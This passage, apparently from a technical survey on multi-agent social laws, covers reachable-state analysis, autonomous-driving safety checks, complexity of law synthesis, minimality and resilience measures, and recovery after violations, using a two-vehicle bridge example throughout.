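Koschi and Althoff attribute most of these cases to measurement errors and gaps in the map, such as a missing lane for a cyclist, rather than to real violations. The figures therefore overstate how often people broke the law. But the program cannot distinguish a real violation from a mapping error, so it has to drop the same assumptions and give up the same space in both cases.

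Pek and Althoff used recordings from the same drives to find out how often their safety check would have overruled the human driver. In the drive with the most interventions, the program made 6,157 checks and failed to verify 101 of them, or 1.64%. They examined each failure by hand. Their percentages correspond to 47 justified interventions and 54 false alarms:

| Cause | Number |
|---|---|
| *Justified* | |
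| The driver was too close to the vehicle ahead | 26 |
| Information about the surroundings was too uncertain | 18 |
| A pedestrian suddenly entered the road | 3 |
| *False alarms* | |
| The prediction did not include right-of-way rules | 33 |
| The software failed to find an existing safe manoeuvre | 14 |
| A vehicle ahead drove off the edge of the map | 7 |

The largest group of false alarms arose because the program assumed too few traffic rules. In one case, it raised an alarm as the test car began to turn right, because an oncoming car could have turned left across its path, even though that car was required to give way. Adding right-of-way rules would remove such alarms, but the safety guarantee would then also depend on drivers giving way.

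Unnecessary interventions would have disrupted driving only modestly on this route. The longest lasted 1.75 s and would have slowed the car by 30%. In the Technical University of Munich press release *Security software for autonomous vehicles*, Althoff said simulations also showed that the safety module did not make the car drive any less well.

### Research since 2025

Recent systems apply the same conditional guarantee to new kinds of planner. In *SanDRA* (2025), a large language model makes the driving decisions and reachability analysis checks them. The system predicts other road users' most likely movements to handle interactions, and the full set of their lawful movements to ensure safety. It also removes options from the automated car's own reachable set that would break the safe-distance rule. The guarantee against collisions covers any behaviour by other road users that follows the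 assumed traffic rules.

*Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) applies the idea to roads where parked cars or buildings block the view. At each step, the car follows an optimistic plan only if it will still have a fallback at the next step that is safe for every state the other agents could reach. If it finds no such plan, it takes the fallback from the previous step. The safety argument depends on the program computing every state the others can reach. However, the program limits these states by traffic rules, so it includes only those the others can reach lawfully.

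A planner that does not rely on traffic law needs some other assumption. *Behavior-Aware Online Prediction of Obstacle Occupancy using Zonotopes* (2025) uses only the observed motion of a nearby vehicle to estimate a set of control actions that would explain that motion, then computes where the vehicle could go if it kept acting within that set. The prediction therefore accounts for a driver who habitually speeds, but it may fail for a law-abiding driver who has been cruising gently and suddenly brakes hard.

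The survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) recommends using the law both to narrow the prediction by assuming compliance and to watch for signs that someone is about to break a rule. Early warning would help in the turning example, where the planner loses one second before it can observe any speeding.

Automated cars may also break traffic rules. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports on a national competition in China in which 20 automated driving systems drove on real roads among virtual vehicles. Across 15 scenarios designed to provoke violations, 85% of the systems crossed or straddled lane markings illegally, and some crossed double solid yellow lines. Because of that design, the results do not show how often such systems break the law in ordinary traffic. Koschi and Althoff's default settings assume that other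 vehicles stay out of lanes meant for the opposite direction. A car that crosses the centre line into such a lane enters space that an oncoming car with these settings would have treated as free.

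## Computing the two sets and designing a law

A designer with a proposed law can compute both reachable sets with the search that found the nine states of the bridge. The search starts with the initial states, adds the successors of every state it finds, and stops when there are no new states to add. For each new state, it should also record the previous state and the joint action that led to it.

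Running the search with every physically possible joint action gives the full reachable set. Running it again with only the lawful joint actions gives the legally reachable set. Subtracting the second set from the first leaves the states that occur only if some agent breaks the law.

At the bridge under law A, which gives vehicle 1 priority, the difference is (W,B), (W,D), (B,D) and (B,B).

The records from the full search show how each of these states can arise. For (W,D), the designer traces them back to (W,B) and then to (W,W). The first violation is the first step of this path, where vehicle 2 goes while both vehicles are waiting, which law A forbids. The recorded path to the collision has the same first violation, except that vehicle 1 goes too.

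A recorded path shows only one way to reach a state. To find every first violation, the designer lists the unlawful arrows that start in legally reachable states, because the system stays in those states until someone breaks the law. Law A has four such arrows. Two start at (W,W), where vehicle 2 goes alone or both vehicles go. The other two start at (B,W), where vehicle 2 drives onto the bridge while vehicle 1 stays or leaves. Three of the four lead out of the legally reachable set. The fourth leads to (D,B), which the vehicles can also reach lawfully, so comparing the two sets of states would not reveal this violation.

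The search examines each state and each arrow at most once, so its running time is linear in the size of the graph. But the graph can be very large. With *n* vehicles, each in one of three possible positions, there are 3ⁿ states, which is about 3.5 billion for 20 vehicles, and a single state can have more than a million joint actions.

### Searching many states at once

Symbolic methods represent a set of states by a formula instead of listing the states one by one. They write each state as a string of bits, and the formula is true for exactly the strings in the set. A binary decision diagram stores such a formula as a flowchart of yes-or-no questions about the bits, asked in a fixed order. It stores identical parts of the flowchart only once.

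Suppose that 20 vehicles use the bridge and we want the set of states with at most one vehicle on it. This set has about 11.5 million members. Two bits can encode each vehicle's position, with the first bit showing whether it is on the bridge. The flowchart goes through the vehicles in turn and only has to track whether one has already been found on the bridge, so it needs at most three questions per vehicle and fewer than 60 altogether. However, the size of a diagram can depend heavily on the order of the questions, and some sets have no small diagram in any order.

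Raimondi and Lomuscio use these diagrams to compute the reachable states of systems with faulty agents. They first combine all the joint actions into one formula for a single step:

*R*(*g*, *g*′) = ⋁ₐ [*t*(*g*, *a*, *g*′) ∧ *P*(*g*, *a*)]

Here *t*(*g*, *a*, *g*′) means that joint action *a* leads from *g* to *g*′, and *P*(*g*, *a*) means that the agents' protocols allow *a* in *g*. The large "or" sign runs over all joint actions, so *R*(*g*, *g*′) is true if at least one of them leads from *g* to *g*′. The reachable set is then a fixed point of the following operation on a set *Q*:

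τ(*Q*) = the states *g* for which *I*(*g*) ∨ ∃*g*′ (*R*(*g*′, *g*) ∧ *Q*(*g*′)) is true

*I*(*g*) means that *g* is an initial state. The operation returns the initial states together with all successors of states in *Q*. Applied to the empty set, it gives the initial states. The next application adds all states one step away, and so on until the set stops changing. Each application processes all the states in *Q* at once.

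Raimondi and Lomuscio's protocols include the faulty actions, so their program computes only the full set. A designer can compute the legally reachable set by repeating the calculation with a stricter *P* that also requires each agent's action to be in its Legal set. Another formula describes the states that are in the full set but not in the legally reachable one, and the program can store this formula as a diagram without listing any states.

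Raimondi and Lomuscio's test case was the bit transmission problem with a faulty receiver. It has about 2,000 combinations of local states and actions, and they put the size of the whole model, including the relations between states, at about four million. The diagrams needed about 1,000 nodes, and checking a formula took about 0.05 seconds on an ordinary computer in 2004. The example is small, but they note that the same technique had already been used to verify other systems with around 10⁴⁰ states.

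Symmetry can also reduce the computation. *Big, but not unruly* (Pedersen, Dyrkolbotn and Kaźmierczak, 2014) studies systems in which the agents are interchangeable, so the next state depends only on how many agents choose each action. With 20 agents and two actions, there are 21 possible counts, compared with 1,048,576 joint actions. For a fixed number of actions, checking a formula takes time polynomial in the number of agents.

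The law may still treat the agents differently. In an example from Pedersen and colleagues, one task succeeds if 80–90% of the agents work on it and another if 20–60% do, so both succeed only with a split of exactly 80 to 20. If 60% of the agents can see what the others choose and respond, but the remaining 40% all choose the second task, the first task fails because at most 60% can work on it. A law that bars half of those 40% from the second task lets both tasks succeed, although it singles out particular agents. The bridge lacks the required symmetry, because once vehicle 1 is on it, "vehicle 1 goes" and "vehicle 2 goes" have different results.

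### What makes checking hard

The difficulty of checking a law depends on how the designer describes the system. In *On the Logic of Normative Systems*, Ågotnes, van der Hoek and colleagues found that checking formulas of normative temporal logic, in which each operator names a law, ranges from P-complete to EXPTIME-hard. A P-complete problem is among the hardest that can be solved in polynomial time. An EXPTIME-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem solvable in exponential time, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve all its instances.

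The problem is easiest when the input lists the graph state by state and specifies every law in the formula. It is harder when the input is a short program that generates the graph, because a program with *n* yes-or-no variables can have 2ⁿ states. Even deciding whether such a program can reach a given state is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. The problem is also harder when the formula leaves a law unspecified and the question is whether some law would make the formula true, because the checker then has to search for a law as well as test it. The EXPTIME-hard case combines a short program with unspecified laws.

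Making permission depend on agents' abilities does not by itself make checking hard. Galimullin and Kuijer prove that checking remains P-complete when the whole graph is given, even if laws can make permission depend on any ATL formula.

### Turning the check into a planning problem

A planner is a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading to a goal. Karpas, Shleyfman and Tennenholtz (2017), in *Automated Verification of Social Law Robustness in STRIPS*, use planners to look for ways a law can fail. STRIPS is a standard language for planning problems. In STRIPS, a state is a set of true facts, and each action has preconditions, facts it makes true, and facts it makes false.

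In the running example, technicians take tools from a toolbox to repair machines. Each technician makes a plan in advance that would work if nobody else were there. A scheduler, assumed to be hostile, then decides who acts next. A law can require technicians to return their tools and to wait until certain preconditions hold, such as a tool being in the toolbox. Waiting can cause deadlock. If one technician holds tool A and waits for B while another holds B and waits for A, neither can continue.

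Karpas and colleagues define two standards for a law:

- A law is rationally robust if all the agents reach their goals whichever individual plans they choose and however the scheduler interleaves them.
- A law is adversarially robust if each agent reaches its goal even when the others use their lawful actions only to obstruct it.

Both standards assume full compliance. They are demanding because every plan that would work for an agent acting alone must also work when other agents are acting. By contrast, Moses and Tennenholtz's condition for a social system requires only that each agent have at least one plan that works.

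If the vehicles act one at a time and vehicle 2 must wait until vehicle 1 is across, Law A meets the first standard but not the second. When both vehicles aim to cross, vehicle 1 eventually does, and vehicle 2 follows. But if vehicle 1's only goal is to obstruct, it can lawfully stay where it is, and vehicle 2 waits forever.

To test rational robustness for *n* agents, Karpas and colleagues make *n* + 1 copies of every fact. Each agent has a private copy that records what would be true if that agent were acting alone, and one shared copy records what is actually true. The planner searches for plans that succeed in every private copy but fail in the shared one. A plan fails if an agent attempts an action whose precondition is false or waits forever.

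If the planner finds a solution, that solution is a counterexample, consisting of a plan for each agent and an order of events in which the plans clash. In the two-tool example, one technician might take A and the other take B before either can take a second tool. If no solution exists and each agent could reach its goal alone, the law is rationally robust. A similar construction tests adversarial robustness by merging all but one of the agents into a single opponent.

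The new problem is only about *n* times as long as the original description, and the designer doesn't have to build the state graph. Planning is PSPACE-complete in general, so the method avoids exponential running time only where planners can exploit the problem's structure.

Karpas and colleagues compared FF, an ordinary planner, with three specialist planners designed to prove that a problem has no solution. They tested the planners on four domains, allowing 30 minutes and 8 GB of memory per problem. The table shows how many problems FF and the best specialist solved, either by finding a failure or by proving that none exists.

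| Domain | Problems | No law: FF | No law: best specialist | Robust law: FF | Robust law: best specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technicians and tools | 11 | 11 | 2 | 11 | 9 |
| Arms stacking blocks | 20 | 20 | 1 | – | – |
| Drivers and trucks | 20 | 13 | 3 | 4 | 16 |
| Aircraft and passengers | 20 | 20 | 3 | 17 | 20 |

FF was much better at finding the failures that could occur without a law, but the specialist planners did better in two of the three domains when a robust law ruled failures out. FF proved all the technicians' laws robust, though slowly. On the largest problem, it took 0.02 seconds to find a failure without the law and almost 28 minutes to prove that the law allowed none. A designer would therefore benefit from running both kinds of planner.

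The counterexamples also helped with writing laws. Karpas and colleagues needed ten attempts to write a law for the drivers. One version let a driver move a package that another driver had already delivered. Later versions left drivers waiting for trucks that never came back, and two made some driver's goal impossible even without the other drivers. The final law includes rules that drivers may handle only their own packages and may board only one truck.

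They found no reasonable law for the arms that stack blocks. If one arm must put block A on B and another must put B on C, each can do its own task alone, but together they have to build a tower in the right order. That requires cooperation, which their laws are not designed to provide.

### Why the best law is not unique

Law A gives priority to vehicle 1, and its mirror image gives priority to vehicle 2. The bridge is symmetrical, so neither law is better. A safe law that sets each vehicle's options separately in each state can let at most one vehicle leave (W,W). If it lets neither leave, nobody crosses. Every such law that lets anyone cross therefore favours one vehicle, and it keeps at most five states.

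A central controller can do better. If each vehicle reports its intended move, the controller can block only the three joint actions that cause a collision, and the other eight states remain reachable. When both vehicles try to go at once, the controller still has to hold one back, but it can choose a different one each time. However, the vehicles must communicate at every step and depend on the controller, which social laws are meant to avoid.

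Moses and Tennenholtz expect a typical system to have many acceptable laws. Their golden mean problem is to find a balance between too few restrictions and too many, and a good solution depends on the application. The designer therefore has to specify a precise standard before an algorithm can search for a law.

### Why finding a law is hard

One natural standard for a law is that every agent can guarantee reaching each of its goals from each of its starting states, as long as the others obey the law. Moses and Tennenholtz prove that finding such a law is NP-complete, even for two agents, by translating 3-SAT, a known NP-complete problem, into the design of a law.

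A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which contains three literals joined by "or". A literal is a variable or its negation. The question is whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. For example:

(*p* or *q* or *r*) and (not *p* or not *q* or *r*)

The corresponding system has two agents. Each has a starting state, a failure state and one goal state for each clause. An action is a choice of a clause and one of its literals, and both agents act once, at the same time. Both enter their failure states if their literals contradict each other, or if they choose the same clause but different literals. Otherwise, each reaches the goal state for the clause it chose.

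If the formula can be satisfied, a suitable law exists. Given a satisfying assignment, the law permits one action per clause, using a literal that the assignment makes true. In the example, setting *p* true and *q* false satisfies the formula, so the law could permit *p* for the first clause and "not *q*" for the second. No two permitted actions clash, and each agent can reach every goal.

Conversely, a suitable law gives a satisfying assignment. For each clause, each agent must have a permitted action that reaches that clause's goal whatever the other agent lawfully does. Both agents must use the same literal for the clause, since they would fail if they used different ones. Literals used for different clauses cannot contradict each other, because one agent might pursue one clause's goal while the other pursues another's. Making all these literals true therefore satisfies every clause.

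A fast general method for finding laws would thus also solve 3-SAT quickly, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT. Checking a proposed law is much easier if it comes with a plan for each start and goal. For each plan, the checker marks the states in which the agent has reached its goal. It then repeatedly marks any state from which the plan leads to a marked state whatever the other agents lawfully do. The plan works if the checker marks every initial state from which the agent might begin it. The check takes polynomial time for a fixed number of agents.

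Moses and Tennenholtz find this somewhat encouraging, because a designer can guess a law, test it and try again before the system runs. Agents that run into a conflict during operation have much less time to solve the same kind of problem. The designer can also change the environment to make a law easier to find, for example by adding traffic lights.

In the version of the golden mean problem where each agent chooses a single strategy, the search is NP-complete in general but polynomial if the number of goals is fixed. If some set of permitted strategies works, it still works when we keep just one successful strategy for each goal and forbid the rest, since this only removes ways for agents to interfere with one another. With 100 strategies, the designer therefore needs to try at most a million combinations for 3 goals, but up to 10⁴⁰ for 20 goals.

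This suggests that a designer can save work by writing compatible routines for a few basic tasks and letting agents combine them, instead of regulating everything agents might want to do. In Moses and Tennenholtz's example, an agent that wants to fill a glass first joins the queue for the sink. If every routine is safe to use alongside the others, agents don't need to check each new plan for conflicts.

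### Searching for richer laws

Galimullin and Kuijer allow the objective to be any ATL formula and to involve several unknown laws at once. Finding the laws is still NP-complete. The main obstacle to proving this was that the conditions in a law might have to be exponentially long, and writing down a guess would then take too long. They show that whenever some formula distinguishes two states, a formula of polynomial size also does, so short conditions are enough.

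Laws with a memory, which can depend on history, are harder to find. Huang and colleagues prove that synthesizing them for objectives in CTL is EXPTIME-complete, compared with NP-complete for laws without a memory. Their method unfolds the system into a tree of all possible futures. A law prunes branches from this tree, and its memory allows it to prune differently each time the system returns to the same state. An automaton then tests whether any pruned tree meets the objective. The result also shows that a law never needs more than an exponential number of normative states.

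Moses and Tennenholtz also allow agents' plans to depend on the past, yet their problem remains NP-complete. They require every plan to finish within a polynomial number of steps, whereas Huang and colleagues' objectives can concern behaviour that continues forever.

Laws with a memory raise a further problem, because an agent that joins later may not know which law is in force. Huang and colleagues compare two laws for a producer serving several consumers, one with a fixed rotation and one with a queue. If every consumer always has a request pending, the two laws produce the same sequence of deliveries, so a newcomer can't tell them apart. If the newcomer can cancel a request and make it again, the order of service may reveal the law. Checking whether a newcomer will always identify the law, however it behaves, takes polynomial time, but checking whether it has some way to identify the law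 is PSPACE-complete.

Worst-case results do not rule out methods that work well on many practical systems. *Automated Norm Synthesis in Planning Environments* (Christelis, 2011) develops conflict-rooted synthesis, which starts from a partial description of the undesirable states and searches the states around them. With 20 vehicles at the bridge, the description "vehicles 1 and 2 are both on the bridge" covers about 387 million states, because it leaves the positions of the other 18 unspecified. Using such descriptions, the method avoids listing every state and produces general rules instead of a separate prohibition for each state.

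Christelis doesn't assume that the designer knows the agents' goals, so in the strictest version of the problem a law must not make any goal unattainable. If any of the eight collision-free states at the bridge might be someone's goal, no memoryless law that restricts the two vehicles separately can meet this standard, because such a law keeps at most five of them reachable. Christelis also allows a relaxed version that reports which goals are lost. In his experiments, the method produced shorter and more general rules than a technique based on model checking, and it handled systems that were too large for that technique. Its language for describing undesirable states is more limited, however.

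### Measuring what a law takes away

When several laws achieve the objective, a designer may prefer the one that restricts agents least. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz call a law useful if it guarantees the safety goals and lets each agent attain its own goals. A useful law is minimal if no other useful law forbids only part of what it forbids.

They illustrate this with robots on a ring of stations, where two robots at the same station have collided. A law that makes every robot move clockwise at every step is useful, but it leaves the robots no choice. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz replace it with two rules:

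- A robot may not stay where it is if the station directly behind it is occupied.
- A robot may move backwards only if the two stations behind it are free.

Robots can now rest or turn back when there is room, and Fitoussi and Tennenholtz prove that the law is minimal. However, robots need sensors to obey it, which the clockwise law does not require. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz therefore propose simplicity as a separate criterion. A law is simpler if agents have to distinguish fewer kinds of state to obey it. The simplest laws give an agent the same permissions in every state, but deciding whether a useful law of this kind exists is NP-hard.

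Making a law minimal by lifting its prohibitions one at a time is hard, because deciding whether even a single prohibition can be lifted is NP-hard. Lifting it may allow one agent to behave in several new ways. Another agent then needs a plan that works against all of them, even though it can find out which one it faces only by acting and watching the result. The problem is easier when each agent's goal is to follow a fixed plan. For this case, Fitoussi and Tennenholtz's algorithm starts with no prohibitions, lets one agent act freely while the other follows its plan, and forbids only those actions that would push the other off its plan. It then swaps the roles, producing a minimal law in polynomial time.

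Minimal laws need not be unique or good. If the only requirement at the bridge is "no collision", a law that makes both vehicles stay in (W,W) and restricts nothing else is minimal. Letting either vehicle leave would make a collision possible, because the other could follow it onto the bridge. Law A is not minimal. It forbids vehicle 1 from driving onto the occupied bridge in (W,B), but no lawful path reaches that state, so a designer could drop the rule.

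Minimality also doesn't measure how far apart two laws are. In *Conservative Social Laws*, Ågotnes and colleagues argue that people accept a law more readily if it changes little, and they propose several ways to measure the change. The most obvious is the Kripke distance, the number of arrows the law deletes. The table applies it to the bridge.

| Law | Arrows deleted | States still reachable |
|---|---|---|
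| Central controller blocks only collisions | 3 | 8 |
| Neither vehicle may leave (W,W) | 3 | 1 |
| Law A without vehicle 1's restriction in (W,B) | 4 | 5 |
| Law A | 6 | 5 |
| Law B | 10 | 5 |

By this count, keeping both vehicles at the start forever is as small a change as blocking only collisions. Law B, which also requires vehicle 1 to keep moving, scores worst, although it is the only law in the table under which both vehicles can guarantee crossing.

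An example from Ågotnes and colleagues gives another reason for caution. An administrator can lend a laptop to the director or to one of three teachers. The director can keep it or give it back, and a teacher can do either of these or pass it to a colleague. The model's facts record only whether the laptop is with the administrator, the director or a teacher, not which teacher has it. Suppose a law forbids the administrator from lending the laptop directly to the first teacher. The Kripke distance is then one, but no CTL formula changes its truth value at the start, because the administrator can still lend the laptop to the other two teachers. If the formulas express everything the designer cares about, the distance should be zero.

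One remedy is to merge states that no formula can distinguish and then count the arrows a law deletes. The three teachers become one state, so the ban on lending to the first of them deletes no arrow. Even then, deleting one arrow can matter much more than deleting another. Suppose the law must leave the director no choice about what happens to the laptop next. It can forbid the director either to keep the laptop or to return it. Each ban deletes one arrow from the merged graph, but the ban on returning the laptop leaves it with the director for ever.

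Another remedy is to list the features the designer wants to preserve, as CTL formulas, and count how many the law destroys. For the laptop, the list could say that it must always remain possible for each of the administrator, a teacher and the director to have it in the future. Forbidding the director to keep the laptop preserves all three features, while forbidding its return destroys the first two. The designer can also rank the features and judge a law by the most important one it destroys, but then a law that destroys every lesser feature counts as a smaller change than a law that destroys only the most important one.

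Finding an effective law with the smallest distance remains NP-hard, because it includes the problem of finding an effective law at all. The measures based on merged states or features depend only on what can happen from the initial state. Law A and the version without vehicle 1's restriction in (W,B) leave the same lawful paths from (W,W), so these measures give them equal scores. The Kripke distance distinguishes them, but it is smaller for the version that lets vehicle 1 drive into vehicle 2 after vehicle 2 has broken the law.

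## When some agents break the law

Law A forbids vehicle 1 to drive onto an occupied bridge, which matters only after vehicle 2 has broken the law by going first. Comparing the full and legally reachable sets does not show how useful such a rule is, because the full set allows any agent to break the law, while the legally reachable set assumes that all agents obey it. Real systems usually fall between the two. In *Robust normative systems and a logic of norm compliance*, Ågotnes and colleagues note that an agent may fail to comply by accident, because it sees an advantage in disobeying, or because it behaves irrationally, as a computer virus might. They ask how much disobedience, whatever its cause, can occur before a law stops working.

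### One reachable set for every coalition

Suppose the agents in a coalition *C* obey the law and all the others may do anything they physically can. Let η be the set of forbidden arrows. Ågotnes and colleagues write η↾*C* for the arrows in η that agents in *C* cause, and they delete only these from the graph. When agents act simultaneously, as at the bridge, the equivalent is to let each agent *i* in *C* choose from Legal*ᵢ*(*q*) and every other agent choose from Able*ᵢ*(*q*).

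Agents outside *C* may obey the law or break it, so adding an agent to *C* can only shrink the reachable set or leave it unchanged. If *C* is empty, the result is the full reachable set, and if *C* contains everyone, it is the legally reachable set. A system of *n* agents has 2ⁿ coalitions (four for the bridge), though several may have the same reachable set.

| Vehicles that comply with law A | Reachable states | Can they collide? |
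|---|---|---|
| neither | 9 | yes |
| only vehicle 1 | 9 | yes |
| only vehicle 2 | 5 | no |
| both | 5 | no |

Law A restricts vehicle 1 only in (W,B). If only vehicle 1 complies, this prevents one of the three ways the vehicles can collide, but vehicle 2 can still leave (W,W) at the same moment as vehicle 1 or drive into vehicle 1 from (B,W). If only vehicle 2 complies, the system never enters (W,B), so vehicle 1 has no opportunity to break the law.

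### Sufficient and necessary coalitions

For a given law and objective, Ågotnes and colleagues define two kinds of coalition:

- *C* is sufficient if the objective holds whenever all the agents in *C* comply, whichever other agents comply as well.
- *C* is necessary if the objective fails whenever at least one agent in *C* does not comply.

Under law A, the coalition containing only vehicle 2 is both sufficient and necessary for "no collision". Every sufficient coalition contains every necessary one, so if two sufficient coalitions have no member in common, no agent is indispensable.

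Whether law A works depends only on whether the vehicle that has to give way obeys it. A designer who trusts vehicle 1 but not vehicle 2 should therefore reverse the roles in law A so that vehicle 1 has to give way.

A designer who does not know which agents are reliable can ask how many must comply. A law is *k*-sufficient if every coalition of at least *k* agents is sufficient. Its resilience is the largest *k* for which the objective is still met when any *k* or fewer agents break the law. With *n* agents, a law of resilience *k* is (*n* − *k*)-sufficient. Resilience is undefined if the objective fails even when every agent complies. Law A has resilience 0 because vehicle 2 can cause a collision by breaking the law alone.

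A bridge law with resilience 1 must prevent a collision even if only one vehicle complies. Each vehicle can rule out a collision by itself only if it stays in (W,W), so the law must keep both at the start and also forbid each from entering an occupied bridge. Neither vehicle ever crosses if both comply, but if exactly one breaks the law, five states are reachable and both vehicles can cross safely. Taking turns does not avoid this problem, because a vehicle that goes on its turn can still meet one that goes out of turn.

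If this law did not forbid entering an occupied bridge, (W,W) would still be the only legally reachable state, but the law's resilience would fall to 0. This shorter law is minimal in Fitoussi and Tennenholtz's sense. Ågotnes and colleagues expect a trade-off between minimality and robustness. If a law is minimal, every agent it restricts is necessary, because an agent ignoring its restrictions has the same effect as the designer lifting them.

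Some claims about robustness can't be expressed just by listing key agents or by counting agents. In an example from Ågotnes and colleagues, a system will not overheat as long as at least one sensor works and either a relief valve or the automatic shutdown works. With three sensors and two valves, the resilience is 2, because three failures could disable all the sensors, or both valves and the shutdown. Yet the system survives four failures if one sensor and one valve still work. Ågotnes and colleagues' logic, Norm Compliance CTL, can express the exact condition. Its formula [*P*]φ means that φ holds whenever the complying coalition satisfies condition *P*, which can refer to particular agents, to their number or to both.

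### Sharing a printer, two scanners and three PCs

The main example in the same paper has four agents at a conference with one printer, two scanners and three PCs:

- Agent *a* needs the printer and a PC.
- Agent *b* needs the printer and a scanner.
- Agent *c* needs a scanner and a PC.
- Agent *d* needs only a scanner.

The agents take turns, and all of them obey the background rules. An agent may not take an item it does not need, two items of the same type, or two new items at once, and it must take a useful item if one is free. The law adds only that an agent holding everything it needs must release it all at its next turn. The objective is that every agent will always eventually have everything it needs.

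Both *a* and *b* are necessary, because either could keep the printer forever and leave the other without it. Together they are not sufficient, because *c* and *d* could each keep a scanner forever, leaving *b* without one. If *c* also complies, only *d* can keep a scanner, and *b* and *c* can share the other. If *d* complies instead of *c*, *b* and *d* can share the scanner that *c* does not keep. Ågotnes and colleagues conclude that {*a*, *b*, *c*} and {*a*, *b*, *d*} are both sufficient. The resilience is 0, because disobedience by *a* alone or *b* alone defeats the objective.

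If *a* leaves, *b* has no rival for the printer, and only the scanners are scarce. One offender can keep one scanner, which leaves the other for the two agents who comply, but two offenders can keep both. Compliance by any two of the three remaining agents is therefore sufficient, and the resilience rises to 1.

Kaźmierczak, Pedersen and Ågotnes (*NORMC*, 2012) found a gap in this reasoning with a program that checks formulas of Norm Compliance CTL. Their model of the example has 62,500 states and 470,596 transitions. The objective can fail even when all four agents comply, because the rules let an agent release one item before it has obtained the other. In the loop the program found, *b* swaps the printer for a scanner and later swaps back, while *a* and *c* pick up and release PCs. None of the three ever holds both items it needs.

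Kaźmierczak and colleagues repaired the law by requiring agents to release nothing until they have everything they need. The program then confirmed that {*a*, *b*, *c*} is sufficient, but {*a*, *b*, *d*} no longer is. An agent outside the coalition can break both the new rule and the old one, so *c* can swap a scanner for a PC and back for ever, never holding both. The objective then fails because it covers every agent, including offenders. Agent *d* cannot block itself this way, because it needs only one item.

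With this repair, the resilience remains 0 after *a* leaves, since *b* and *c* could each keep swapping. If the new rule is instead a background rule that everyone obeys, the original conclusions hold, including the rise from 0 to 1. A resilience figure therefore means little unless the designer also specifies which rules the agents might break.

### When more compliance defeats the objective

The definition of a sufficient coalition covers larger coalitions because additional compliance can make an objective fail. Suppose that vehicle 2 is sometimes an ambulance, so the designer wants it to be possible for vehicle 2 to cross first. This objective holds if only vehicle 1 obeys law A but fails if vehicle 2 also obeys it, so vehicle 1 alone is not a sufficient coalition.

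This can happen because the objective only requires that a suitable path exist. If an objective concerns all paths, having more agents comply cannot make it fail, by the preservation theorem for universal formulas. For such an objective, a designer can test whether *C* is sufficient by deleting the arrows forbidden to *C* and checking the objective once, which takes polynomial time.

For objectives in general, Ågotnes and colleagues prove that the test is co-NP-complete. A "no" answer is easy to confirm with one coalition that contains *C* and for which the objective fails, but finding that coalition may require a long search. With 30 agents, about a million coalitions contain a given coalition of 10.

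The proof translates a known hard problem, deciding whether a logical formula is true for every assignment of true and false to its variables. The system has one agent for each variable. At one point on the path, that agent can either move to a state marked with its variable, which the law forbids, or bypass it. The marked state is reachable if the agent is free to break the law and unreachable if it complies, so every coalition corresponds to one assignment. The objective is the original formula with each variable replaced by "some path leads to a state marked with this variable". The empty coalition is sufficient exactly when the formula is true for every assignment.

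Computing the resilience can require many checks, even when each one is easy. For example, a designer who tests every possible trio of offenders needs 1,140 checks to establish that a law for 20 agents has a resilience of at least 3 for an "on all paths" objective.

Finding a law is harder still when only a given coalition is reliable. The designer then needs a law for which this coalition is sufficient, and Ågotnes and colleagues prove that deciding whether one exists is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. This class contains both NP and co-NP, and most computer scientists believe that its hardest problems are harder than those of either. Even a designer who guesses the right law has to solve a co-NP-complete problem to check it. For "on all paths" objectives the check is quick, so the search is no harder than an NP problem.

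Ågotnes and colleagues do not limit the search to laws that restrict only the reliable agents, because rules for the other agents may bring better results if some of them happen to comply.

### Predictable disobedience

In these definitions, an agent either belongs to the coalition and always complies, or is free to do anything. Knobbout and Dastani allow seven assumptions about a group of agents: three forms of obedience, three forms of disobedience, and no assumption at all. A designer can choose one assumption for the agents who pursue a goal and another for everyone else.

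Predictable disobedience can be as useful to other agents as obedience. In Knobbout and Dastani's tunnel example, the first train can get through safely if the second is certain to obey the norm against waiting at the start. If the second is certain to disobey, the first can go at once because the tunnel will be empty. The first train lacks a safe plan only when it cannot tell whether the second will obey.

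The weakest form of obedience requires at least one member of the group to obey the norms addressed to it at every step, though not necessarily the same member each time. At the bridge, this assumption excludes nothing, because Law A never restricts both vehicles in the same state. At least one of them is therefore obeying at every step, even when they collide.

Strong assumptions can be impossible to satisfy. One example is the assumption that the two trains always break every norm. They cannot break the norm against waiting and the norm against entering together at the same step, because the second train would have to both wait and go.

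Despite this variety, checking a formula takes polynomial time. Knobbout and Dastani add to each state a record of the norms just broken, then treat the task as a game. The agents pursuing the goal lose at once if they break the assumption about their own conduct. If only the others break theirs, the goal counts as achieved. The remaining game is an ordinary ATL problem.

A coalition may also need to comply only part of the time. At the bridge, vehicle 2 needs to obey only until vehicle 1 is across. Norm Compliance CTL can describe more agents joining the complying coalition after some steps, but not members leaving it. Ågotnes and colleagues suggest adding an operator for this.

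### Recovering from a violation

After a violation, the system may be in a state it could not have reached if every agent had complied. Whether it can recover depends on what the law requires in that state. A state is recoverable if the system cannot reach a bad state from it as long as every agent complies from then on.

A designer can find these states by searching backwards from the bad states, repeatedly adding every state from which a lawful step leads to one already found. All the remaining states are recoverable. Under law A, the search stops immediately because no lawful step leads from another state into the collision. Three of the four legally unreachable states, (W,B), (W,D) and (B,D), are therefore recoverable. Without vehicle 1's restriction in (W,B), only two would be.

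Recovery in this sense guarantees safety but not progress, since even law B lets vehicle 2 block the bridge forever in (W,B). The designer can add a rule that vehicle 2 must go if it is on the bridge while vehicle 1 is waiting. If both vehicles obey law B and this extra rule from (W,B) onwards, both have crossed after three steps.

Logicians call such a rule a contrary-to-duty obligation, which specifies what an agent should do once it or another agent has broken another rule. *Modeling Normative Multi-Agent Systems from a Kelsenian Perspective* (2017) gives an electronic commerce example in which all agents must bid for a task and a further norm applies if one refuses.

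If a violation is not recorded in the state, the law needs memory to determine whether an obligation to make amends is still in force. *Linking sanctions to norms in practice* (2022) compares the number of repair actions along a path with the number of violations that still needed repair. A law based on this comparison would have to keep a running count.

After a collision, the vehicles can only stay where they are, so no law can help. They would need a new action, such as reversing. Galimullin and colleagues ask whether granting and removing actions, in a sequence below a given length, can make an objective true. They limit the length because large changes to a system may be costly or impossible. They prove that the problem is NP-complete, even if the designer may only grant actions or only remove them.

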